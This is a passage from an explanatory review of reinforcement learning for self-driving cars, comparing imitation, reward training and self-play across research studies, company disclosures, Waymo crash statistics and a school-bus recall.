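Training on the road is also slow. MILER's billion training steps would take a real car more than three years of continuous driving at ten steps per second. Voogd and colleagues add that the law does not allow such training in real traffic and that it is often limited to closed tracks. Wayve's experiment is therefore important mainly as an early demonstration. More recent tests use simulators because learning to drive in complex traffic involves far more mistakes than a safety driver can prevent.

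The largest field test put 100 automated vehicles into ordinary traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lee and Bayen, 2024) describes the learned controllers used in the test. They were designed to reduce stop-and-go waves, which form when one driver brakes, the next brakes a little harder, and the disturbance travels backwards through dense traffic. The repeated braking and accelerating wastes fuel. A car that keeps a steadier speed can absorb part of the wave.

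Each car acted on its own basic sensor readings, and the controllers were compatible with ordinary adaptive cruise control. *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025) puts the energy savings around the controlled cars at 15 to 20 per cent. Traffic on a public motorway varies by hour and by lane, so some of the savings may have other causes.

Reinforcement learning may not have been necessary for this result. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) describes a car in the same experiment that was controlled by a formula written by engineers. Roadside cameras that track every vehicle on the motorway showed that this car made speeds in its lane steadier. To show that learning helps, researchers would have to compare learned and engineer-written controllers in similar traffic.

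### Why narrow tasks transferred first

In all of these tests, the learned policy made only some of the decisions that a driver makes:

| Test | The policy's task | What people or other systems did |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning to Drive in a Day* | Following a lane | A safety driver prevented accidents |
| Voogd and colleagues | Steering along a path | Chose the path and controlled the speed |
| Steinecker and colleagues, 2025 | Driving a virtual car along a path | Chose the path and made the real car follow |
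| Steinecker and colleagues, 2026 | The same, with fixed obstacles | Chose the route, recognised obstacles and made the real car follow |
| Huang and colleagues | Choosing speed and curvature | Chose the route, recognised objects and braked in emergencies |
| Jang and colleagues | Smoothing the car's speed | Human drivers steered |

Small errors in such tasks are usually easy to correct, and a conventional controller can make many of the corrections even if the simulator modelled the tyres inaccurately. But if a policy misjudges an oncoming driver during an unprotected left turn, accurate steering cannot correct that mistake.

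Low speed also makes sensing errors less dangerous. At a braking rate of 4 metres per second squared, a car needs about 2 metres to stop from 15 kilometres per hour and 24 metres from 50, not counting any delay. MILER's map reached less than 30 metres ahead, and with its gentle braking limit the vehicle needed 28.4 metres to stop from 35 kilometres per hour. Steinecker and colleagues think this is why the policy did not drive much faster even when they commanded a higher speed.

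Narrow tasks are also easier to test. A policy that cannot follow a lane leaves it within seconds, so engineers can soon find the fault and try again. Dangerous misunderstandings with other drivers may occur only once in thousands of kilometres, so a few laps of a test track will almost never reveal them. Xiaomi's demonstration with DriveZero's teacher on a crowded road involved much more interaction with other drivers than most of these tests, but it was a single drive.

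## Comparisons of imitation, reinforcement learning and the two combined

Two studies tested imitation, reinforcement learning and a combination of the two on the same scenes. In both, the combination had the fewest crashes in difficult traffic. Several newer studies compare driving models with and without reward training. Most find that it helps, but how much depends heavily on how good the imitation was to begin with. Almost all the scores come from simulators.

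### Waymo's combined objective

In 2022, Lu and colleagues trained a policy on two objectives at once:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\,[\log \pi(a\mid s)]$$

The first term is the expected return from the policy's own driving in the simulator, and the second is the behaviour-cloning objective. The weight λ sets how much return the policy may give up to resemble the human drivers more closely. Both terms affect what the policy learns in situations that the recordings cover. The recordings don't cover situations such as the car having drifted half off the road, so there the policy learns mainly from the reward.

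This division of labour allowed a simple reward based only on the distances to the nearest vehicle and to the road edge. The edge penalty starts when the car is one metre inside the road edge and reaches its maximum of 2 points when the car is one metre outside. The reward has no terms for comfort or red lights, and in the main comparison none for progress, so the policy had to learn these from the human drivers.

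Lu and colleagues sorted test scenes by how likely a classifier thought a crash or near miss was. A failure is a collision or road departure during a ten-second scene. All the policies in this table trained on the hardest tenth of the training scenes:

| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance driven, relative to the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
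| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Combined | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

The study's main result is that the combined method had over 38 per cent fewer failures than closed-loop imitation on the hardest scenes. Closed-loop imitation is a demanding baseline because it was also trained in the simulator, though without a reward. Compared with plain cloning, the reduction is 55 per cent. Over all scenes, closed-loop imitation failed slightly less often than the combined method, but the gap is about as large as the variation between training runs.

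The combined policy also covered less distance, which gave it fewer chances to crash. In a separate experiment, a small reward for progress made it drive considerably further without many more failures. The problem was worse for the policy trained only with rewards. It swerved, accelerated abruptly and in one scene slowed down in a junction, where another car hit it from behind. The collision was partly due to the simulator, because the other car was replaying a recording and could not brake.

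Lu and colleagues also examined 40 failures each of a closed-loop imitation policy and a policy combining imitation with reinforcement learning. The imitation policy clipped the side of another object in 16 cases and left the road in 8, compared with 8 and 2 for the combined policy. A policy can graze a parked car while staying within centimetres of the human's path, and an imitation objective hardly penalizes that. However, seven of the combined policy's failures came from moving into the wrong lane or merging badly, compared with none for the imitation policy.

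### RAD: how much imitation to keep

RAD applies the same idea to a network that drives from camera images. Gao and colleagues first trained it on 2,000 hours of human driving. It then practised in 3,968 reconstructed scenes of dense, risky traffic, with 32 simulations running in parallel. During this practice, the training program alternated between reinforcement learning and imitation, and the team varied the ratio between the two. The results come from 337 other scenes of the same kind:

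| Reinforcement learning steps per imitation step | Scenes with a collision | Average distance from the human path |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 22.9% | 0.24 m |
| 2 | 13.7% | 0.27 m |
| 4 | 8.9% | 0.26 m |
| 8 | 12.5% | 0.32 m |
| Reinforcement learning only | 14.3% | 0.35 m |

This is one of the cleanest comparisons because the network, data and test scenes stay the same. But the policy in the last row was also trained by imitation before reinforcement learning, so that row does not show the effect of reinforcement learning alone.

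Imitation alone led to collisions in 77 scenes and the best mixture, at a ratio of four, in 30, a gap too large to be due to chance. The difference between 30 collisions at a ratio of four and 42 at a ratio of eight could well be due to chance. Gao and colleagues also chose the ratio on the same scenes they used for the final result, which makes that result look a little better than it would on new scenes. They describe the collision rate as three times lower than that of imitation methods, a comparison with another group's planner, VADv2, whose rate was 27.0 per cent. The rate is 2.6 times lower than that of RAD's own network trained only by imitation.

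RAD's training supplements the reward with extra objectives that indicate in which direction the policy should correct a mistake. After a collision with something ahead, they make all slower speeds more probable, and if the obstacle is on the left, they make all steering to the right more probable. In another experiment, training without these objectives gave a collision rate of 24.9 per cent, no better than with imitation alone. An ordinary reward measures only how bad the outcome was, whereas these objectives also indicate roughly what the car should have done instead. A label contains the same kind of information, but here a program generates it automatically.

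### CLEAR and PerlAD: adding rewards to models that already drive

In *CLEAR*, Shi, Cai and colleagues at Qualcomm (2026) started from a vision-language-action model, a network that plans a path from camera images and text instructions. The model had learned by imitating about 3.1 million examples of expert driving in CARLA. For reinforcement learning, they froze its image and language networks and trained a small network to correct its plans by shifting the path sideways at four points and adjusting the target speed. The reward, taken from CaRL, is given for completing the route and reduced for infractions.

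On a CARLA benchmark of 36 routes, each one to two kilometres long, the model's driving score rose from 18.4 out of 100 after imitation learning to 39.9 after reinforcement learning. The number of routes it succeeded on rose from zero to nine. Small errors have plenty of time to compound on routes this long.

The gain was much smaller on Bench2Drive, whose 220 routes average only 150 metres. SimLingo, which was trained by imitation without reinforcement learning, scored 85.1, and the version of CLEAR that uses the same language model scored 85.9. The differences on individual skills were larger and went in both directions. CLEAR succeeded more often at giving way (69 per cent against 53) and overtaking (66 against 57), but less often on routes that test traffic signs (68 against 83) and emergency braking (83 against 88).

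Reinforcement learning from camera images is also slow. CLEAR ran 64 copies of CARLA on 32 older graphics processors, with the driving model on eight newer ones, and took about six days to complete 100 million steps. It averaged about 190 steps per second, compared with 1.2 million for Gigaflow, which draws no images. A shorter training run of 10 million steps, with smaller mini-batches, scored 12.7, below the imitation model it started from, so too little reinforcement learning can leave a model worse than imitation alone.

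*PerlAD* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids generating new images during training. Its system plans the path by imitation and uses reinforcement learning only for the speed. For each moment in a set of drives recorded in CARLA, the policy receives the stored camera images and tries 32 target speeds between 0 and 12 metres per second. A simple simulator works out the outcome of each speed over the next two seconds, and training makes the speeds that score above the group's average more probable. Another network predicts how nearby vehicles would respond to the car's plan, but in 70 of 200 test cases where the car braked suddenly or changed lanes abruptly, the simulated vehicles still collided with it.

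Every trial starts from a recorded image, so training never includes views of the road from positions the car would reach only through the policy's own errors. The policy learns to choose a better speed from the recorded car's position. This is only part of the practice that closed-loop training offers.

In a test on ten routes, the driving score was 32.8 when the system imitated the expert's speeds and 65.0 when it learned them from rewards. Two further improvements raised it to 74.0, and collisions fell from 0.74 to 0.09 per 100 metres. Training used eight graphics processors. Two details of the reward are worth noting:

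- Crossing a double solid line costs 30 points, as much as hitting another vehicle.
- One term penalizes distance from the recorded drive. Without it, the score fell from 74.0 to 65.7, partly because no other term covers traffic signs.

On the full set of 220 Bench2Drive routes, PerlAD scored 78.7, compared with 44.5 for SparseDrive, the imitation-trained planner it builds on. But SimLingo scored 85.1 on the same benchmark without any reinforcement learning. SimLingo's training data and network differ from PerlAD's, so comparing their scores does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Still, a large gain over one imitation baseline may be due as much to a weak baseline as to the reward. PerlAD's imitation examples come from Think2Drive, a driving program that itself learned by reinforcement learning in CARLA, rather than from human drivers.

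### OPTED: a teacher instead of trial and error

In OPTED, a teacher trained by reinforcement learning corrects the camera-based student in the computationally demanding simulator, so reinforcement learning doesn't have to run there. Da Col and colleagues tested whether this performs worse than training the student directly on the reward. They used policies that receive lists of objects, because only with these was it feasible to run direct reinforcement learning to the end. OPTED matched the closed-loop performance of direct reinforcement learning with about a thousand times fewer interactions between the student and the simulator. The teacher still needs long training, but each step takes little compute.

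For camera-based models, the useful comparison is with another way of correcting the student. RoaD also lets the student drive, but it uses the recorded human path to decide which of the student's own plans to reinforce. These are the results on 441 reconstructed scenes:

| Training | TransFuser: score | TransFuser: at-fault collisions | VaVAM: score | VaVAM: at-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
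| Original model | 26.5% | 10.2% | 3.9% | 18.6% |
| More cloning | 12.8% | 26.0% | 25.2% | 12.8% |
| Correction towards the human path (RoaD) | 32.9% | 17.1% | 30.7% | 11.0% |
| Correction by the teacher (OPTED) | 41.8% | 23.4% | 37.1% | 13.5% |

OPTED had the highest overall score for both models, but RoaD's cars caused fewer collisions. The score also counts other problems, such as leaving the road. With OPTED, TransFuser drove 0.43 kilometres per infraction instead of 0.23, even though it caused a collision in more than twice as many scenes. Whether this is an improvement depends on how serious the collisions were, which the table does not show.

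### Thirty minutes of human driving

The studies above start with human or expert driving and use a reward to improve on it. Cornelisse and colleagues reversed this order and asked how little human driving data is enough to correct a policy that learns mainly by self-play.

The study's reward is deliberately simple. A car gains 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 1 for a collision or for leaving the road. The reward does not favour driving on the correct side of the road or at a reasonable speed, so cars trained by self-play can learn habits that people do not share. The trained cars drove very fast and squeezed through narrow gaps. They finished their drives in 3.8 seconds on average, compared with 6.4 for the version with human data. Discounting contributes to this difference, because at the study's discount factor of 0.99 per step, a goal reached after 3.8 seconds is worth 30 per cent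 more than one reached after 6.4.

To correct these habits, the team first trained a small network by behaviour cloning. This network, the anchor, then stays fixed while a new policy learns by self-play. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_a \tau(a\mid o)\,\log\frac{\tau(a\mid o)}{\pi_\theta(a\mid o)}\right]$$

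The first part is the usual PPO loss, which falls as the policy earns more reward. In the second part, *o* is what the car observes, τ is the anchor and π is the policy. The sum in this part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero when the policy's probability for each action equals the anchor's.

For example, suppose the anchor would wait at a junction with a probability of 0.9 and go with a probability of 0.1. If the policy gives each choice 0.5, the divergence is 0.37. If it waits with a probability of only 0.01, the divergence is 3.8. The team set λ to 0.075, so these values add 0.03 and 0.29 to the loss. The penalty is small for a moderate difference from human behaviour, but about ten times larger for almost never doing what people usually do. The policy can still depart from the anchor if the reward is large enough.

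Waymo's imitation term compares the policy with human drivers only in the recorded situations. The anchor is a network, so it can produce an output in any situation the policy reaches, though that output may be poor far from the recordings. The anchor trained on 30 minutes of data safely completed only 37 per cent of the test drives when driving alone, while the policy it guided safely completed 97 per cent, so self-play evidently corrected most of the anchor's mistakes.

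The main test used 10,000 unseen scenes, in which the other road users repeat recorded human movements. SMART is an imitation-trained model of traffic.

| Human demonstrations | At-fault collisions, self-play with anchor | At-fault collisions, SMART |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% (no anchor) | – |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 25.0% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 12.5% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 6.9% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 3.3% |
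| 52 days | – | 1.6% |

Thirty minutes of human demonstrations cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and more data made no clear difference. However, the policy trained with demonstrations left the road more often, in 1.4 per cent of scenes instead of 0.6 per cent. The overall success rate hardly changed, at 96.7 per cent without human data and 96.8 per cent with 30 minutes of it.

Its collisions were also less violent. The share that changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour fell from 23.3 to 2.0 per cent. These figures are approximate, because those published for the policy without an anchor are inconsistent. The shares of collisions above each threshold of speed change imply an average change of at least 2.6 metres per second, but the paper reports 2.1.

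The comparison does not settle whether pure self-play needs human data. The baseline without an anchor had only the bare reward, while Gigaflow used nine reward terms and random variations to produce careful driving. Cornelisse and colleagues show that a short recording can replace at least some of that work, but they did not test whether it would improve a policy like Gigaflow's.

### What the 2,500-fold saving leaves out

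Thirty minutes is 200 scenes of nine seconds each, and the full Waymo dataset has 500,000 such scenes, which gives the paper's factor of 2,500. This factor includes only the driving that the policy copies. Self-play also needs roads, starting positions and goals, which came from up to 50,000 recorded scenes, or 125 hours of traffic. Each car's goal is the last recorded position of the road user it replaces.

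These scenes turn out to matter more than the demonstrations. Cornelisse and colleagues varied the number of scenes, which they call maps, and tested the policies on 200 difficult ones with many crossing paths:

| Maps used in self-play | At-fault collisions, no demonstrations | At-fault collisions, 30 minutes of demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.2% | 34.6% |
| 100 | 29.9% | 18.0% |
| 1,000 | 7.6% | 5.9% |
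| 10,000 | 4.1% | 2.4% |
| 50,000 | 4.9% | 2.6% |

For the same number of maps, adding demonstrations reduces collisions by between a fifth and a half. Increasing the number of maps from 10 to 10,000 reduces them by more than 90 per cent. A policy trained on only a few streets still drives badly on new ones, even if it has learned human driving habits. Beyond 10,000 maps, the differences are within the margin of error.

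The gap between the methods is also smaller in the difficult scenes. SMART, trained on the full dataset and then fine-tuned in closed loop, caused collisions in 2.7 per cent of them, almost the same rate as the best policy with 30 minutes of demonstrations. Counting all collisions, SMART had slightly fewer, 5.4 per cent against 6.0. The policy with 30 minutes of demonstrations used far less human data, but in this test it was no safer than SMART, the best imitation model.

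The self-play run took 15 hours on one consumer graphics processor and covered 20 billion steps, equal to about 63 years of driving. Other groups can easily check it because it needs little computing power.

A related method, *SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025), uses more human data for its anchor, a large imitation model trained on the full Waymo dataset. It also reverses the divergence, which then mainly penalizes actions that are unlikely under the anchor, and adds a reward for human-like actions. On Waymo's measure of realism, the anchor raised the score of self-play from 0.710 to 0.741, while the best imitation model scored 0.766. Cornelisse and colleagues found the same order in their test, with 0.680 for plain self-play, 0.725 with the anchor and 0.755 for SMART. Imitation therefore still has the advantage when the aim is to simulate human traffic rather than to drive safely.

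### When the test resembles the reward

Several of these systems took a test that measured much the same thing as their reward:

| System | What the reward measures | What the main test measures |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's combined policy | Distance to vehicles and the road edge | Collisions and road departures |
| RAD | Collisions and departures from the human path | The same, plus smoothness |
| CLEAR | Route completion, reduced by infractions | The same |
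| PerlAD | Collisions, lane lines, progress and distance from the recording | Route completion, reduced by infractions |
| Self-play with an anchor | Goals, collisions and road departures | The same, plus impact speed and realism |

The imitation baselines did not train on these measures, so they start at a disadvantage. This is acceptable when the measure is something people care about, such as avoiding collisions, but a good score can hide bad driving that it does not measure. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their reward has the same best solution as the benchmark's score, and ask how to write a good reward for driving that no such score describes. For Cornelisse and colleagues, impact speed and realism are more informative results than the number of goals reached, because their reward includes neither.

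A policy can also score well because the traffic in the test behaves like the traffic in training. Cornelisse and colleagues trained some policies among recorded road users. When tested on other recordings, these policies caused collisions in 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of scenes, a lower rate than any policy from self-play. When copies of the same policy drove all the vehicles, the rate rose to between 0.8 and 1.2 per cent, because the policies had learned to drive around traffic that never reacts.

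None of these comparisons took place among real drivers, who react to the car. A replay can test only whether the car fits in with what people did when it was not there. It therefore cannot show whether 30 minutes of demonstrations makes a policy understandable to people, because that depends on how they react.

### The strongest case for imitation alone

The imitation baselines in these studies are often old or small. KE:SAI released a better one, an open driving model, on 2 November 2026. Its announcement has the same title as Wayve's 2018 experiment, *Learning to Drive in a Day*, but here the day refers to the training time. The model has 68 million parameters, uses a single front camera, and trained on about 1,800 hours of public driving data in less than a day on eight graphics processors.

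KE:SAI reports that it drives better in the AlpaSim simulator than NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 and 1.5. Alpamayo 1 learned from 80,000 hours of driving, about 44 times as much as KE:SAI. AlpaSim is a closed-loop test, and NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* describes its challenge as measuring how long a model can drive without causing an incident. In theory, we would expect imitation to struggle in this kind of test.

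None of the model's three training stages uses a reward or practice in a simulator:

- In pretraining, the network learns to recognise road users and the layout of the road from annotated examples.
- In midtraining, it receives the car's speed and learns to plan a path by copying human drivers, without being told where to go.
- In posttraining, it learns to follow points on the intended route. The program hides all of these points in three quarters of the examples, so the network cannot simply steer from one to the next.

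KE:SAI adds each input only after the network has learned to drive without it, which is meant to prevent two shortcuts. A network given the car's speed can imitate people well by holding that speed, because most recorded driving continues at its current speed, but it then brakes too late when the car ahead slows down. A network given route points can follow them off the road. The planner also uses a diffusion method, which can select one of several possible paths at a fork, whereas a network that minimises its average error may plan a path between them.

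These changes address some of the same failures that other groups use reinforcement learning to fix. KE:SAI's model is a version of TransFuser, the design whose score OPTED raised from 26.5 to 41.8 per cent. Alpamayo 1.5 scored 55.2 per cent in OPTED's tests, and KE:SAI's model scored higher than Alpamayo 1.5 in KE:SAI's tests. The two sets of tests may differ, but these results suggest that better imitation can improve a model as much as adding a teacher trained with rewards.

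About seven hours of the training data came from AlpaSim's training scenes, so the model had some practice with the kind of place where it was tested. KE:SAI compares the model on six benchmarks with the best policies that also learned only by imitation, not with those trained on rewards. The model also depends more on labels than any of the self-play systems do, because it needs both annotated road users and human paths.

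Because the data, code and weights are public, other groups can now run a fairer comparison. They could train one copy of the model on more human driving and another by reinforcement learning, for the same computing time, and test both on measures that neither was trained on.

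## What companies with vehicles on the road disclose

Waymo, Tesla and the truck-software company PlusAI say they use reinforcement learning to train systems for public roads. None has published its reward function, so nobody outside these companies can check how it weighs safety against progress. Their documents describe some of the human data, the simulators and the safety checks around the learned policy.

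### Waymo's driver, simulator and critic

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three systems that share one large underlying model. The Driver plans the car's path, the Simulator generates traffic and sensor readings, and the Critic evaluates driving. Waymo trains a large version of each, then a smaller one to reproduce its output, because the large versions are too slow to run in a car or to simulate hundreds of millions of miles.

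Reinforcement learning takes place in what Waymo calls the inner loop, where the Driver acts in the Simulator and receives "rewards or penalties based on its actions". Waymo does not list the reward's terms or weights. It says that the underlying model outputs explicit objects and road layouts as well as the internal values that networks usually pass to each other, and that these outputs provide feedback for reinforcement learning that a program can verify.

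The outer loop starts with real driverless trips. The Critic flags poor driving, Waymo generates a better alternative for the same event, and the Driver trains on it. These alternatives work much like labels, except that software produces them. Waymo used to rely heavily on recordings of human drivers, but its driverless mileage now far exceeds the mileage in those recordings.

Human judgement still enters through the Critic. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), engineers tune the Critic to catch problems ranging from traffic violations to uncomfortable braking. Someone has to decide what counts as uncomfortable and how much discomfort matters compared with arriving late.

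Waymo argues that without a good Critic, the Driver risks "grading its own homework". But the two are only partly separate, because both come from the same underlying model. If that model mistakes a traffic officer for an ordinary pedestrian, the Driver may fail to follow the officer's signal and the Critic may not flag the error.

According to the same document, closed-loop simulation, in which the surrounding traffic reacts to the car, makes reinforcement learning possible. In Waymo's 2022 experiment, the other vehicles still repeated their recorded movements.

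During the drive, an independent layer checks every path the Waymo Driver proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks those that break a limit or risk a collision. It has the same role as a shield, but Waymo describes it as AI-based and says it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning. The proof behind Responsibility-Sensitive Safety depends on a fixed formula, so any learned part of Waymo's checker needs the same kind of testing as the policy it checks.

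### PlusAI's self-play for trucks

PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, from March 2026, describes SuperDrive, a system that builds on more than 7 million miles of expert driving. The company adds self-play because it wants the truck to drive more safely than the experts and to practise dangerous situations that are rare on the road.

Academic self-play systems mostly simulate cars on local streets. PlusAI added heavy trucks and motorways, where speeds differ more and a truck has to choose its lane well before an exit. Each simulated driver pursues its own goal, under strict constraints against deliberate collisions and leaving the road. Engineers can create conflicts, for instance by ordering 60 per cent of the drivers to change lanes at once.

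PlusAI describes the reward only as "safe, steady progress", without saying how much risk the truck may take to save a minute. It reports that polite behaviour, such as letting another vehicle merge, appears without any rule for it. Self-play can also produce habits that people find strange, as Cornelisse and colleagues warned, and PlusAI notes that lawful but unnatural driving can cause crashes. The expert recordings may help prevent such driving. PlusAI gives no crash figures to support its statement that SuperDrive's safety is "now moving beyond human capability".

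SuperDrive's planner proposes several paths, and a layer called Guardrails screens them for collisions and other basic problems. The truck then follows the best path that passes. Screening works only if at least one proposed path is safe, so safety still depends on the learned planner.

### Tesla, NVIDIA and Wayve

Tesla sells Full Self-Driving (Supervised) to private owners, who must watch the road and take over when necessary. Electrek reproduces the company's release notes for version 14.3, which list an upgraded reinforcement-learning stage. Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.11* (2026), the notes for a June update, lists the same item.

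TeslaMagz's *V14.3 (2026.2.9.6) Software Update* has a more specific entry, which reports that Tesla improved the handling of small animals by training on harder examples and "adding rewards for better proactive safety". The entry does not explain what the new rewards measure, but companies rarely disclose that they changed a reward to correct a particular behaviour. Changing rewards in this way resembles the trial-and-error design that Knox and colleagues found in research teams, although Tesla can also collect difficult cases from its customers' cars, as it did for complicated traffic lights.

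Tesla's head of AI has presented a neural network that generates video for eight cameras at once, according to a summary of the talk by Merritt, who posts about Tesla online. Tesla uses the network for testing, training and reinforcement learning. Engineers can add to the video a pedestrian or a car that cuts in, and can replay an old failure with a new version of the software.

Tesla's performance claims are harder to use. In November 2026, it announced a 25-fold drop in drivers' critical interventions with version 15. Nedelea notes in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that the company did not give the baseline. The drop could be from one intervention every 100 miles to one every 2,500, or from one every 10,000 miles to one every 250,000.

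NVIDIA publishes a reward and its weights as an example for developers who use its training software, not as the reward of a particular car. Progress has a weight of 1, a collision −10, leaving the road −5 and distance from the recorded path −0.01. If progress runs from 0 to 1 over a scene and the distance term is ignored, a crash halfway scores −9.5. Driving then scores higher on average than standing still unless the car crashes in more than about one drive in ten. NVIDIA calls this a first reward and advises developers to add terms for the failures they observe.

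The model in this example, Alpamayo 1.5, has 10 billion parameters and first learned from recorded expert driving. NVIDIA also supplies a learned traffic model, so the other vehicles can react to the car during reinforcement learning.

Wayve's clearest statements about reinforcement learning concern its early prototype, the car that learned to drive in a day. In Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*, chief executive Alex Kendall recalls that the system could soon drive around the block with less than 40 hours of driving data from around Cambridge. The Decoder reports that GAIA-1, a later Wayve model, learned from 4,700 hours of driving in London and generates driving videos for training and testing. An announcement by Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, an investor, mentions robotaxi trials with Uber from 2026 and a "safety-by-design architecture", a phrase that does not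 identify what checks the car's plans.

| Company | Human driving data | Reward | Simulator | Check during the drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Manual driving, now outweighed by its own driverless trips | Not public | Generated traffic and sensor readings | Separate layer checks every path |
| PlusAI | Over 7 million miles | "Safe, steady progress" | Self-play with trucks and cars | Guardrails screens several paths |
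| Tesla | Amount not public; hard cases from customers' cars | Not public | Generated video for eight cameras | Human driver |
| NVIDIA (example for developers) | Recorded expert driving | Four terms with weights | Reconstructed drives | Left to the developer |
| Wayve (early prototype) | Under 40 hours | Distance before the safety driver took over | None, trained on the road | Safety driver |

Xiaomi has disclosed more about its reward than Waymo, PlusAI or Tesla, because it published the formula for DriveZero's teacher.

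### How often Waymo's driverless cars crash

These crashes are hard to compare with those of human drivers because the reporting rules differ. Until 2025, US companies had to report even trivial contact, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. To account for this, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases.

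The study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation that insurers fund. It covers July 2021 to December 2024. The researchers reduced 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents, then removed those that happened off public roads, occurred with the automation switched off, or involved no real crash. They judged 22 per cent of the remaining 736 to be certainly or possibly reportable.

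Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or one per 780,000 miles, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). That rate is 68 per cent lower than human drivers' in the same areas. The reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix, 71 per cent in Los Angeles and 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher than the human rate. Judging crashes from written descriptions is subjective, but at the human rate Waymo would have had about 200 reportable crashes, so a few misjudgements cannot explain the overall result.

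Waymo's newer published figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. It reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury than the human rate predicts, and 95 per cent fewer with a serious injury or death. The second figure is based on about three crashes, compared with a predicted 58. If the human rate is treated as exact, the uncertainty from chance alone puts that reduction between roughly 85 and 99 per cent.

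The method follows *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo. The human crash rates come from police reports in the same counties, and Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that people do not report. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent.

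The location weighting may be one reason Waymo finds a much larger reduction in San Francisco than Teoh and colleagues, who used the average for the whole urban area. The two also count different kinds of crash. For injury crashes across all cities, the estimated reductions are similar, at 82 and 81 per cent.

| Type of injury crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 |
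| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |

Rear-end crashes fell least, probably because a car has little control over the driver behind it. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40 per cent less often. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across all US driverless operators. Its results also point to fewer junction and single-vehicle crashes, but it cannot measure crash rates because it does not use mileage.

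Waymo's explanation of its method also affects how to read the national average of one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres, which Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite. A collision between two cars is one crash but involves two crashed vehicles. Waymo gives national figures for 2022 of 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. The 829,000 kilometres fits the crash figure. By the crashed-vehicle figure, an average vehicle is in a police-reported crash about every 490,000 kilometres, which is an easier standard for a single car to beat.

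These figures are not enough to establish how often the cars kill people. Waymo states that it has not driven enough miles for a statistically meaningful comparison of deaths. Its total is just short of the 275 million miles that a fleet without a single death would need under the RAND calculation.

### Why the training method cannot take the credit

These crash rates are strong evidence about Waymo's whole service, but they do not measure what reinforcement learning contributes. The cars have laser scanners, radar and detailed maps. They keep to speed limits, have no driver who could be drunk, and can request help from a person. The onboard layer may reject a dangerous path proposed by the learned Driver. Waymo also decides where and in what weather the cars operate.

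The published totals combine all software and hardware versions since driverless service began, and Waymo does not say when it added reinforcement learning to each one. Some cars travel without passengers, so there are fewer people to injure. This probably explains little of the 82 per cent fall in injury crashes, since crashes in which an airbag opened in any vehicle fell by the same percentage.

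To isolate the effect of the training method on crashes, Waymo would have to run two versions of the Driver that differ only in how they learned, on similar streets at similar times. If one had the current rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and the other had a rate 20 per cent lower, each would have to drive about 530 million miles to give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. That is almost twice the total distance Waymo's driverless cars have covered. Even if one version halved the rate, each would need about 70 million miles. Companies can compare versions much faster in simulation, but the result depends on the simulator.

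### The recall over stopped school buses

Crash totals can also leave out dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone. In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for these buses and then drove on too early.

Waymo gave the fullest public explanation in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle-safety regulator. Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. This caused no known problem until a software release on 20 August changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, when a car was waiting for a school bus, the system could determine that the car was blocking the bus or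 another priority vehicle, and drive on to get out of the way.

Waymo identified the first known case on 22 September and installed a correction in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

Both aims were reasonable, but the system applied them in the wrong order. A change in prediction can cause this kind of failure even if the designers don't change the weights in the score. Suppose, as an invented example, that a car loses 1 point for every second it blocks a priority vehicle and 20 points for passing a stopped school bus. While it predicts that the bus will stay where it is, it loses no points by waiting. If a new version predicts that the bus driver wants to move, passing scores better whenever the car expects to wait more than 20 seconds.

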